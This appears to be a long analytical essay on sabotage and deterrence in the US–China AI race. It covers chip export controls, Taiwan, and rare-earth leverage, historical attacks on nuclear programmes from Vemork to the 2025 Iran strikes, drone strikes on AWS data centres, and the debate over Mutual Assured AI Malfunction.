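McKinney and Harris wrote before October 2022, when the United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. A small change to the first example shows how much such controls matter. Suppose they cut the laggard off from the factory, so that it needs 42 months whether or not the factory exists. The leader still needs 24 months with the factory and 48 without it.

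The controls increase the leader's lead from 6 months to 18, but they also mean that destroying the factory would no longer delay the laggard. With or without the controls, an attack would put the laggard 6 months ahead. Before the controls, this would have improved its position relative to the leader by 12 months but delayed its own work by 12 months. With them, its position would improve by 24 months without any delay.

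In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) also make this argument, but without figures. If Chinese leaders came to believe they were falling irrevocably behind in AI, they would have another reason to take Taiwan, because doing so would stop the flow of leading chips to the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise think an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's, and could even give China a decisive advantage.

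An attack on Taiwan seems unlikely to give China a decisive advantage quickly, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working. Suppose the United States has 10 units of computing power and had been adding 10 a year, while China has 1. Suppose China makes 4% as much each year, which is about the most that Epoch AI expects from Huawei compared with Nvidia in 2026. If American supply stopped completely, China would need more than 22 years to catch up at that rate, or over four if it doubled its output every year. Some American chips would wear out in that time, but the United States would also be building factories elsewhere. An attack would therefore be more likely to gain China time than to put it ahead, unless the race was already very close.

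Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also argue that China's opportunity is shrinking. TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in 2025 and has committed over $100 billion to expanding there. At the time, even these chips had to return to Taiwan for packaging, the step that assembles them into working units, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick did not expect the United States to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. In the example, once new factories cut the time the leader needs without Taiwan from 48 months to below 42, the laggard can no longer take the lead by attacking. A laggard that expects this has a reason to attack earlier, like the declining state in Powell's model of preventive war.

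Taiwan has its own reasons to slow the move. Its government lets companies take abroad only technology that is two generations behind the newest, an official told legislators, according to TVBS News. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) describes a general pattern in which a state that controls a hub resists other states' efforts to diversify, because it has leverage only while they depend on it. The rule keeps the United States interested in defending Taiwan, but it also keeps the island valuable as a target.

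AI would probably not be China's main reason for an invasion. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to matter most, and they say Xi Jinping has reasons to wait, including a fragile economy and doubts about the army's readiness. Chinese leaders may also think the Americans are exaggerating how close they are to AGI. The controls cover only advanced chips, so China probably still has a lot to lose if factories that also supply ordinary ones are destroyed.

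### Dependence in both directions

China has bottlenecks of its own to use against the United States. Political scientists call this "weaponized interdependence". *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

In *Weaponized interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that globalisation does not spread power evenly, because in many networks most traffic comes to pass through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information about whatever passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. It can also cut an adversary off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their evidence comes from the internet and from SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. They also expect a state's success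 to depend on its domestic institutions, since a government with authority over a hub still needs the legal means to use it.

Farrell and Newman's cases are mostly about American power over others, but in the dispute over chips and minerals, each side controls something the other needs. China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). These metals go into the strong magnets in electric motors and weapons.

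Suppose that cutting off a rival costs a state 2 in lost sales and costs the rival 10, and that setting back the rival's AI programme is worth 8 to the state. If the rival cannot retaliate, the cut-off is worth 8 − 2 = 6. If the rival can retaliate in kind, the cut-off is worth 8 − 2 − 10 = −4, so the state keeps trading. Now suppose the state builds up stocks and finds other suppliers, so that retaliation costs it only 3. The cut-off is then worth 8 − 2 − 3 = 3, and the state goes ahead. Becoming less dependent on a rival makes a state safer, but it also removes a reason for restraint.

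### Chips and rare earths, 2024–2026

China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024. Many observers saw the ban as retaliation for wider American chip controls, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths.

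That October China went much further, announcing that foreign companies would need its permission to export products from third countries if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the products' value. Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software, as Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) recounts. Within weeks he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a one-year truce.

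Both governments seem to have backed down, but neither gave up its power to restrict exports to the other. China paused its October rules on rare-earth exports but kept the April licences, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025). Trump said Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips would still not go to China. Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States in the first half of 2026 were about 20% below their 2022–2024 average, according to customs data in 24 Канал's *Торгова війна на паузі* (2026).

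On 9 November 2026 China extended the pause, but only until 10 January 2027. A week later, as Trump set off to meet Xi again, the United States closed a gap in its chip controls that had let Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expected these rentals to supply a quarter of China's AI capacity by the end of the year.

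According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the new rule requires a data centre anywhere in the world to get a licence for advanced American chips if it will offer Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s provide. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must also identify their end users. The rule combines Farrell and Newman's two effects, because the United States would learn who is using its chips and could cut them off.

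China called the rule economic coercion and promised to respond, but on 24 November it also extended its suspension of the 2024 minerals ban, until 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, told Voice of America that China had extended a pause without dismantling its controls, and that it still banned exports to American military users. Such short pauses let China keep trading while maintaining the threat of reinstating the ban.

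Fear of a wider break may have restrained Washington too. The Commerce Department had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). He was speaking of relations in general, so this is only indirect evidence that rare earths influenced the delay.

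A government can reverse export controls within days, which it could not do with an attack on Taiwan's factories. Each side can impose a small restriction, see how the other reacts and back down if it has gone too far. A misjudgement therefore does much less damage, so governments take the risk more often. But every restriction also gives the target a reason to find other suppliers. Tom's Hardware expected companies to use the truce to stockpile and look for alternatives, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think China's leverage may diminish over time. If the United States secures its own magnets before China can make enough advanced chips, the United States will have less to fear from tightening its controls, and China will have less to lose if Taiwan's factories stop.

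## How much delay sabotage buys

An attack that puts a facility out of action for a year may delay its owner's programme by much less, because the owner can make repairs, move work to other sites, hide whatever it rebuilds and spend more. An attacker who wants to gain time therefore has to estimate how much later the rival will finish because of the attack.

Suppose a programme has 24 months of work left and an attack adds 12 months of rebuilding. At the old pace, it would finish in 36 months. But the attack frightens the government into spending more, and the programme works 1.5 times as fast. It finishes the 36 months of work in 24, so the attack causes no delay.

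If T is the months of work left, D the months that the attack adds, and m the programme's speed afterwards compared with before,

**delay = (T + D)/m − T**

The target makes up all the lost time if m is at least 1 + D/T.

| Months of work left | Months added | Speed afterwards | Finishes in | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 | 1 | 36 months | 12 months |
| 24 | 12 | 1.2 | 30 months | 6 months |
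| 24 | 12 | 1.5 | 24 months | None |
| 24 | 12 | 2 | 18 months | 6 months early |
| 6 | 12 | 1.5 | 12 months | 6 months |

The same damage causes a longer delay late in a programme, because the target has less work left to speed up. The delay is also longer if the extra effort takes time to organise. If the programme in the first example can work faster only after 12 months of repairs, it needs 12 + 24/1.5 = 28 months, a delay of 4 months.

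A programme can respond to sabotage by increasing its effort only if it wasn't already doing all it could. A government that has been funding a bomb project half-heartedly can double the budget, but one that already employs every physicist it can find has no more to hire. Sabotage is therefore more likely to backfire against a rival that was not trying very hard.

In the sabotage condition, p′, the rival's chance of winning after a successful attack, has to account for this response. In the original example, cutting the leader's chance from 70% to 40% was worthwhile for a laggard that feared being shut out. If the leader's extra effort brings its chance back up to 60%, the laggard gains only 0.5 × 0.1 × 95 = 4.75, which is less than the cost of 12, so the attack is no longer worthwhile.

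### Heavy water and reactors

Nuclear programmes supply nearly all the evidence on what happens after an attack.

| Target and date | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-water plant at Vemork, Norway, February 1943 | Production equipment and about 500 kg of heavy water | Production resumed within months |
| Vemork again, November 1943, and a ferry carrying its stock, February 1944 | Parts of the plant, then most of the remaining heavy water | Germany abandoned production there |
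| Osirak reactor, Iraq, June 1981 | Reactor wrecked before it had started up | Never rebuilt, but Iraq turned to enriching uranium |
| Reactor near Deir ez-Zor, Syria, September 2007 | Reactor destroyed before it had started up | Never rebuilt, as far as is publicly known |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, around 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Number in use back to roughly its old level within about a year |
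| Iranian nuclear sites, June 2025 | Three enrichment plants destroyed or badly damaged | No confirmed recovery by November 2026 |

German physicists wanted heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, for a reactor that could run on natural uranium. Norwegian commandos carried out a precise attack on the Vemork heavy-water plant in February 1943, but it was producing again within months. An American bombing raid in November barely damaged the heavy-water equipment and killed more than 20 Norwegian civilians. But the raid persuaded the Germans that the plant would never be safe, so they decided to ship the remaining heavy water to Germany. Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing 18 people. The delay was longer than the damage alone would have caused because the Germans gave up on the site.

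Kurt Diebner, a leading German physicist, later blamed the loss of Norwegian heavy water for Germany's failure to get a reactor running before the war ended. He may have been right, but Germany was not close to a bomb, so the Allies delayed a programme that was very unlikely to produce one anyway.

The argument over Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor is about what Iraq would have done without it. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used Iraqi sources and interviews with scientists to argue that before the raid Iraq was drifting towards the ability to build a bomb, but had no firm plan or dedicated weapons programme. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would have made it hard to misuse in secret. After the raid, Saddam Hussein set up a secret programme to enrich uranium, with far more people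 and money.

Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Others who knew the programme have accused him of exaggerating, so his figures are better evidence that it grew than of how much it grew.

Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, when the Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections after it ended the programme. With a working reactor, it might have had one before it invaded Kuwait. Saddam's interest in a bomb also predates the raid. *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Brands and Palkki, 2011) uses captured Iraqi records to show that he was already talking in the late 1970s about how nuclear weapons would help him fight Israel. He might eventually have expanded the programme even if Israel had done nothing.

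Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor may have both delayed Iraq's nuclear program and spurred it on. It closed one route to a bomb, probably a slow and closely watched one, and gave Iraq a reason to work much harder on another that outsiders could not see. When the air campaign began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). Inspectors later found more than twenty. Iraq still had no bomb ten years after the raid, but that was because the war over Kuwait interrupted the program before it succeeded.

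Syria is the best case for an attacker. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor on 6 September 2007, and American officials said the following year that North Korea had helped build it. Syria denied that it was a reactor, cleared away the ruins and put up another building. Syria did not retaliate, and nobody has shown that it tried again. Israel did not admit to the attack until 2018.

A country's ability to find another route to a bomb seems to have mattered more than how much the attack destroyed. Syria had a single key facility, which it could not have built without foreign help, and within four years of the attack it was in a civil war. Iraq could not replace its reactor either, because France never rebuilt it, but it had the oil money and the scientists to try another method.

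### Centrifuges

An enrichment plant is harder to disable than a reactor because it consists of thousands of similar machines. If a thousand break, the others can keep working while the owner brings in spares.

David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated in December 2010 that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. They thought the Stuxnet worm might well be the reason. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also saw the number of centrifuges in use there fall from about 4,900 in mid-2009 to under 3,800 in early 2010. By November 2010 the number was back to about 4,800.

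Yet the plant's output of low-enriched uranium rose over the same period, from very roughly 85 kg a month in late 2009 to 120 kg a month in 2010. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) argued from such figures that Stuxnet did little to slow Iran, and that its discovery may even have helped Iran by making its engineers more careful. At the other extreme, American officials told the journalist David Sanger that their internal estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years.

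These views conflict less than they seem to. Barzashka compares Iran's output with its earlier output, while the officials compare it with what Iran would have produced without Stuxnet. Suppose output grew from 85 kg a month to 120, but would have reached 150 without the worm. Iran would then have fallen behind even though its output rose. Nobody knows how much Iran would have produced without Stuxnet, but the delay was probably months rather than years. An 18-month delay is hard to reconcile with a plant that had most of its machines back within a year. The higher estimate also comes from anonymous officials in one of the governments widely believed to be responsible, and they did not publish their reasoning.

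The strikes of June 2025 did far more damage. Israel attacked Iran between 13 and 24 June, and the United States hit three sites on 22 June. Before the strikes, Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed in its three enrichment plants, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Satellite images indicated direct hits on the underground halls of both plants at Natanz, and the agency expected very significant damage at Fordow, the third plant. The attackers also hit workshops where Iran made parts for new centrifuges.

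But the strikes are not known to have destroyed the uranium the plants had already enriched. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched up to 60% on the day the attacks began. Reaching 60% takes most of the work needed to reach bomb grade, which is around 90%. According to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, the agency considers the stockpile enough for ten bombs if Iran enriches it further, and believes about half of it was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan.

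Ynet also reports American intelligence estimates that Iran could probably have built a bomb three to six months after deciding to before the strikes, and would have needed about nine months to a year afterwards. The strikes therefore added about six months, much less than the one to two years a Pentagon spokesman claimed in July 2025. These estimates count from the day Iran decides to build a bomb, which it has always denied wanting to do. They do not mean that the strikes delayed an actual bomb by six months, or that Iran was ever going to build one.

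A second war began on 28 February 2026, and about two months later the intelligence estimate had not changed. American forces had mostly attacked conventional military targets, though the war did some further damage to nuclear sites. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) lists damage to the entrance buildings of one Natanz plant and severe damage to a heavy-water plant. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, told Ynet's source that Iran still had all its nuclear material as far as anyone knew, probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach.

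The true delay could be longer than the estimates suggest, because Israel has killed several of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. Albright argues that their deaths make it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. He says that bombs can destroy know-how, even though they can't destroy knowledge. By know-how he means tacit knowledge that has no backup, the kind that made A. Q. Khan so valuable to Pakistan.

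### What the attackers can no longer see

The strikes also left other governments knowing much less about Iran's programme. Inspectors had been inside Fordow on 10 June 2025, three days before the first attack. On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day and they never went.

In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The two sides agreed in September on how inspections could resume, but Iran declared the agreement over in November. By February 2026 the agency had written to Iran about regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels.

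In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where Iran's fourth enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed sites* (2026) reports that Iran had not said what had happened to its highly enriched uranium, and that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the last quarter. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* adds that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, and that its board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September.

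If an attack causes inspectors to lose sight of a programme, the lost warning can cancel out the delay. Suppose that before June 2025 a dash for a bomb would have taken Iran three to six months, and inspectors would have noticed it within one. Other governments would then have had two to five months to respond. If a dash now takes nine months to a year but goes unnoticed for eight months, they have only one to four. The attack would have added six months to Iran's schedule but removed seven months of warning. Intelligence services may notice sooner than that, and Israel clearly had good sources inside Iran.

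The uncertainty also makes it more tempting to attack again on suspicion, as Debs and Monteiro's theory would predict. Iran has its own reasons for refusing inspectors. In February 2026 it told the agency that normal inspections were not feasible while the threats against it continued.

### Which programmes get attacked

A handful of cases might mislead if attackers choose unusual targets. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) collects the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. Counting attacks that governments only considered brings in cases such as the American debate over China in 1963–64. The paper compares all these cases statistically with the many pairs of states in which no attack came up.

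A state was more likely to attack another state's nuclear programme, or seriously consider doing so, if the two had fought before, if the other state was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests were very different. Fuhrmann and Kreps interpret all three as signs of how threatening the other state's bomb would be.

These mainly measure W − L in the sabotage condition. Governments seem to consider attacking when they dread the result of doing nothing, as the theory predicts. But dread does not make an attack more effective, so a government that is frightened enough may go ahead with one that delays its rival very little.

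*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011) examines whether each historical attack on a nuclear programme slowed the target's progress towards a bomb, either directly, by destroying something it needed, or indirectly, for instance by making foreign suppliers more cautious. Only some did, and those successes depended on circumstances that an attacker cannot count on, such as the target having few key facilities and the attacker having good intelligence about where they are.

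The cases probably overstate how effective an average attack would be, because governments tend to go ahead when a target looks easy and call off attacks that look likely to fail. If the United States had attacked China's programme without knowing where all the sites were, the cases might now include a conspicuous failure.

### Data centres under attack

Attackers have also damaged data centres, though not to win a race for AI. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, one of its early missile strikes hit a Ukrainian government data centre, according to Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022). Ukraine had changed its law a week before the invasion to let the government move its data abroad. Public services kept running from data centres elsewhere in Europe.

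The first known military attack to put a major commercial cloud provider's sites out of service came four years later. Early on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second war on Iran, drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) reported that it was not yet clear whether Iran had meant to hit them. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

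AWS greatly underestimated how long repairs would take. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reported that two days after the attack, the company expected to need "at least a day" to fully restore power and connectivity. By the end of April it expected to need several more months, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*. Fighting had meanwhile disrupted a second group of facilities in Bahrain, taking all of the company's operations there offline.

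On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS said that some of the data was permanently lost. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that the loss covered everything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three zones in the Emirates. Repairs were continuing at the other two zones, and AWS promised to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

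The customers recovered much faster than the buildings. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully back, according to Centrum.cz. AWS said that most customers in the Emirates had been able to restart in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). The attack interrupted a well-prepared company like Careem for a day, but anyone whose only copy of their data was in an affected building lost it permanently.

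Few machines seem to have been destroyed. According to Centrum.cz, an internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider listed 14 server racks out of action at the worst-hit site in the Emirates and another five affected. If this is right, damage to buildings, power and cooling kept the site closed longer than the loss of computers would have. Repeated attacks added to the delay, as did the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which made it slow and expensive to bring in heavy equipment.

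AWS divides each region into separate zones so that a fire or power cut in one does not stop the others. The zones are typically within about 100 km of each other, a spacing suited to accidents but not to war. In Bahrain, the damage to more than one zone exceeded what the design could withstand.

As at Vemork, the owners' reactions may matter more than the damage. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for a planned 5-gigawatt data-centre complex in the Emirates, and that officials there had suggested building underground. But EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in late October that builders had mostly carried on with over $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf. The Emirates was considering spreading the 5-gigawatt complex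 across the country. Iranian officials were still making threats, including one from the speaker of parliament against anyone who gives money, land or energy to AI companies he accuses of aiding attacks.

### What an AI programme would lose

The damaged sites in the Gulf were ordinary cloud facilities. A leading AI developer would have more trouble moving its work elsewhere, because it needs tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips close together, and few places have that many to spare. Its sites are also much more expensive. The Hindustan Times article puts AI capacity at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, so replacing a site the size of New Carlisle would cost over $50 billion.

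Some parts of an AI programme take much longer to replace than others. A developer can restore model weights and code from a copy in hours or days. New chips may take months to arrive, or longer if every factory is fully booked, and large electrical transformers often take two years or more. Skilled staff are the hardest to replace, although an attack on a building might not harm them.

An AI model's weights, like Iran's enriched uranium, are compact and can survive the destruction of the facility that produced them. Unlike uranium, weights can also be copied, so a developer can keep them on several continents.

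Suppose a training run has three months left when an attack destroys its data centre. The developer has a recent copy of the half-trained model elsewhere, but needs a month to set up at another site, which has only half as many suitable chips. The remaining work takes six months there, so the run finishes four months late, even if rebuilding the original site takes two years. If the developer can make up the shortfall with chips that were serving customers, the delay shrinks to one month. Without a copy elsewhere, it would have to start the run again.

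The delay also depends on which input was scarce. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models two rival states that each try to expand their supply of AI chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers while degrading the other's. Each input takes a different amount of time to add, and chips are of little use without electricity. If a developer has chips for 10 units of computing but electricity for only 6, destroying 3 units' worth of chips would not reduce its output, but cutting its electricity to 4 units would reduce it by a third. Clancy and Naugle have not yet turned their diagrams into a simulation, so they give no estimate of how long any real attack would delay a developer.

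Rapid growth also shrinks the delay over time. Suppose a developer has 10 units of computing power, which has been doubling every year, and an attack destroys 3. The remaining 7 are what it had about six months earlier. If new chips continue to arrive as planned, it will have 17 units after a year instead of 20, which puts it less than three months behind schedule. After two years it will have 37 instead of 40 and be little more than a month behind. The delay shrinks this way only if deliveries continue, so losing a shared chip factory would be much worse than losing a data centre.

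A few months may still matter a lot in the AI race, even though six months made little strategic difference in Iran, which was not racing anyone to finish first. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models was only about seven months, so a four-month delay to the leader's most important training run could use up more than half its lead. The leader might also struggle to make up the time by working 1.5 times as hard, since the biggest AI companies are already buying chips and power about as fast as they can get them. But a government that had left AI to private companies could respond to an attack by taking over chips from all of them, and might end up with a larger programme than the one that was attacked.

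## Threatening sabotage to deter a race to superintelligence

Sabotage that would delay the leader by only a few months might still be useful as a threat. If the leader expects a bid for dominance to be sabotaged, it may never make one, in which case no attack is needed. This is deterrence, which means discouraging a rival from doing something by making it expect to be worse off if it does.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published the best-known proposal of this kind in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in retaliation.

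The idea of threatening data centres is slightly older than MAIM. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called in TIME for an international moratorium on frontier AI, whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute whose author does not speak for the institute, starts from his proposal. Yudkowsky wanted the threat to enforce a treaty, but Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM can work without one as long as rivals recognise how easily they could disable each other's projects.

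### The claim and the advice

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states have two reasons to fear a rival's superintelligence. The rival might control it and use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, including itself. They expect states to disable a rival's project rather than wait to see which happens.

Even a state that trusts the leader's intentions could fear an accident. Suppose coming second is worth 40, as in the milder case of the sabotage condition, but the winner has a 25% chance of losing control of its AI, an outcome worth −100 to everyone. Coming second is then worth 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 100 = 5, which is as bad as being shut out.

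But the same danger makes winning less attractive. If the laggard's own project is equally risky, winning is worth 50 to it instead of 100. Sabotage that cuts the leader's chance of winning by 15 percentage points on average then gains the laggard only 0.15 × 45 = 6.75, much less than the assumed cost of 12. A state that fears an accident gains little by changing who wins, so it needs to slow the whole race, including its own project.

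Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the copies made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

They describe the possible responses as an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and rises to covert sabotage. They put stealing model weights on the same rung as covert sabotage, presumably because theft also shrinks the leader's advantage. The next rungs are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and then physical attacks on the same targets, which they think are probably unnecessary. At the top, a state attacks many data centres at once or threatens things unrelated to AI.

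According to Hendrycks and colleagues, MAIM already describes the situation between the AI superpowers, because large AI projects are easy to damage and hard to protect. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Hackers and disloyal employees could still sabotage it.

Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that governments keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage, through an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres. This would resemble the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, leaving each vulnerable to the other. They advise governments to make clear in advance how they would respond to a rival's bid for superintelligence, to keep AI chips away from rogue states and terrorists, and to build large data centres far from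 cities. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a rival's site and report only whether it was breaking the rules, without revealing its secrets.

A government could agree that rivals would sabotage a bid for superintelligence but still reject the advice to leave its data centres exposed. Washington, for example, might expect China to sabotage any American bid and respond by fortifying its data centres.

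### When the threat is enough

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded for RAND within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They object that even a believable threat might not deter a state from pursuing superintelligence. Giving up its programme leaves the state about as badly off as having a rival destroy it, so it has little to lose by continuing.

Suppose the leader gets W if its bid succeeds, B if it holds back, and S if sabotage stops the bid. If z is the chance that sabotage stops the bid, bidding is worth (1 − z)W + zS. The leader does better to hold back when

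**z > (W − B) / (W − S)**

With W at 100, the table shows how likely sabotage has to be.

| What the leader loses if sabotage stops its bid | B | S | Chance of being stopped needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what it would have given up anyway | 60 | 60 | No chance short of certainty is enough |
| Expensive facilities as well | 60 | 40 | Above 67% |
| Far more, because a wider conflict follows | 60 | 0 | Above 40% |
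| Expensive facilities, when restraint pays better | 80 | 40 | Above 33% |

Rehman and colleagues are describing the first row, which is an extreme case. A leader that holds back keeps its data centres and can go on selling ordinary AI services, which it couldn't do if they were destroyed. But they are right that being able to stop a project isn't enough to deter it. The leader must also stand to lose something that it would have kept by holding back.

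Another difficulty, raised in the MIRI essay, is that sabotage may only delay the leader. Developers can go back to an earlier copy of a damaged model, and according to the essay, even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the second row of the table, suppose a sabotaged leader still has an even chance of finishing first. S is then 70 instead of 40, which is better than holding back, so the leader bids even if sabotage is certain.

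A state that cannot stop a rival's bid for superintelligence might threaten to harm the rival in other ways. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial, which is threatening to make the bid fail. The MIRI essay warns that MAIM would probably have to rely on punishment, which carries a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer these critics. They expect sabotage to work well because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They also argue that sabotage can be useful without stopping a determined leader. Mild attacks would show the leader how alarmed its rivals were, and the leader would spend money on protection that it could have spent on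 research. If it still fortified its sites and refused to negotiate, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerence.

The point about cost is reasonable. The last point is weaker, because a leader that only feared sabotage would also fortify its sites. This is the security dilemma again, and it would be worst after a few mild attacks had confirmed the leader's fears. Recovery times also matter, since the customers of a damaged data centre can sometimes move elsewhere in a day.

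MAIM can work only if a rival can recognise a bid for dominance, detect it in time and delay it long enough to matter. The leader must also believe that the rival will attack if the leader makes a bid and won't attack otherwise.

### Drawing the line early enough

A fully automated AI laboratory is a clear enough red line, but the MIRI essay argues that it comes very late. A rival might need two months to notice that a recursion has begun, one to decide what to do and one to carry out an attack. It would have eight months to spare if the recursion took a year to produce superintelligence, but the attack would come a month too late if the recursion took three months.

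Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion lasting months to years, which would leave plenty of time. They add that if it were faster, governments could agree on earlier lines, using the inspections that MAIM would help bring about.

The MIRI essay argues that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to tell whether its rival has crossed the line, but hopes to get them by threatening to attack a rival that crosses it. The state could avoid this problem by threatening targets that are easier to see, such as ordinary data centres or assets unconnected with AI. But that would be blackmail over things the rival is entitled to have, and according to the essay it has no known precedent.

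Deterrence can also fail through "salami slicing", in which the leader advances in steps too small to justify an attack. AI systems already help with AI research, and their contribution may grow smoothly until humans have little left to do. Suppose each of ten steps raises the leader's chance of a decisive advantage by 5 percentage points. A rival that would lose 95 if the leader gained that advantage has an expected loss of 4.75 from each step, less than the 12 it would lose by attacking. Its expected loss from all ten steps is 47.5. A rival that looks ahead would attack early to prevent the later steps, but a government that debates each step on its own, or hopes that each will be the last, may never act.

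Developers can also give a model new abilities without intending to. Training a model to program well will probably make it better at AI research too. The MIRI essay points out that developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at, for example, finding weaknesses in software. Developers may also improve a finished model by giving it better tools, and a foreign government has to judge all this from outside.

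For these reasons the essay would draw the line much further back, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. If the line in the earlier example fell nine months before the recursion, when the developer assembles its chips, the rival would have eight months to spare even if the recursion took only three months.

Drawing the line early makes the threat less credible, because the same chips can serve ordinary customers and crossing the line is therefore weaker evidence of a bid for superintelligence. In the earlier worked case on intelligence, an attack was worthwhile only if a state was about 84% sure that its rival was close to finishing. If only half of all data centres above a certain size would ever support a bid, a threat to attack all of them is hard to believe. A limit low enough to prevent frontier AI would also have to cover sites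 that American companies already run. By the essay's own account, its approach would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics ask for too much precision. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested this by taking down the American power grid. Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew there would be no response.

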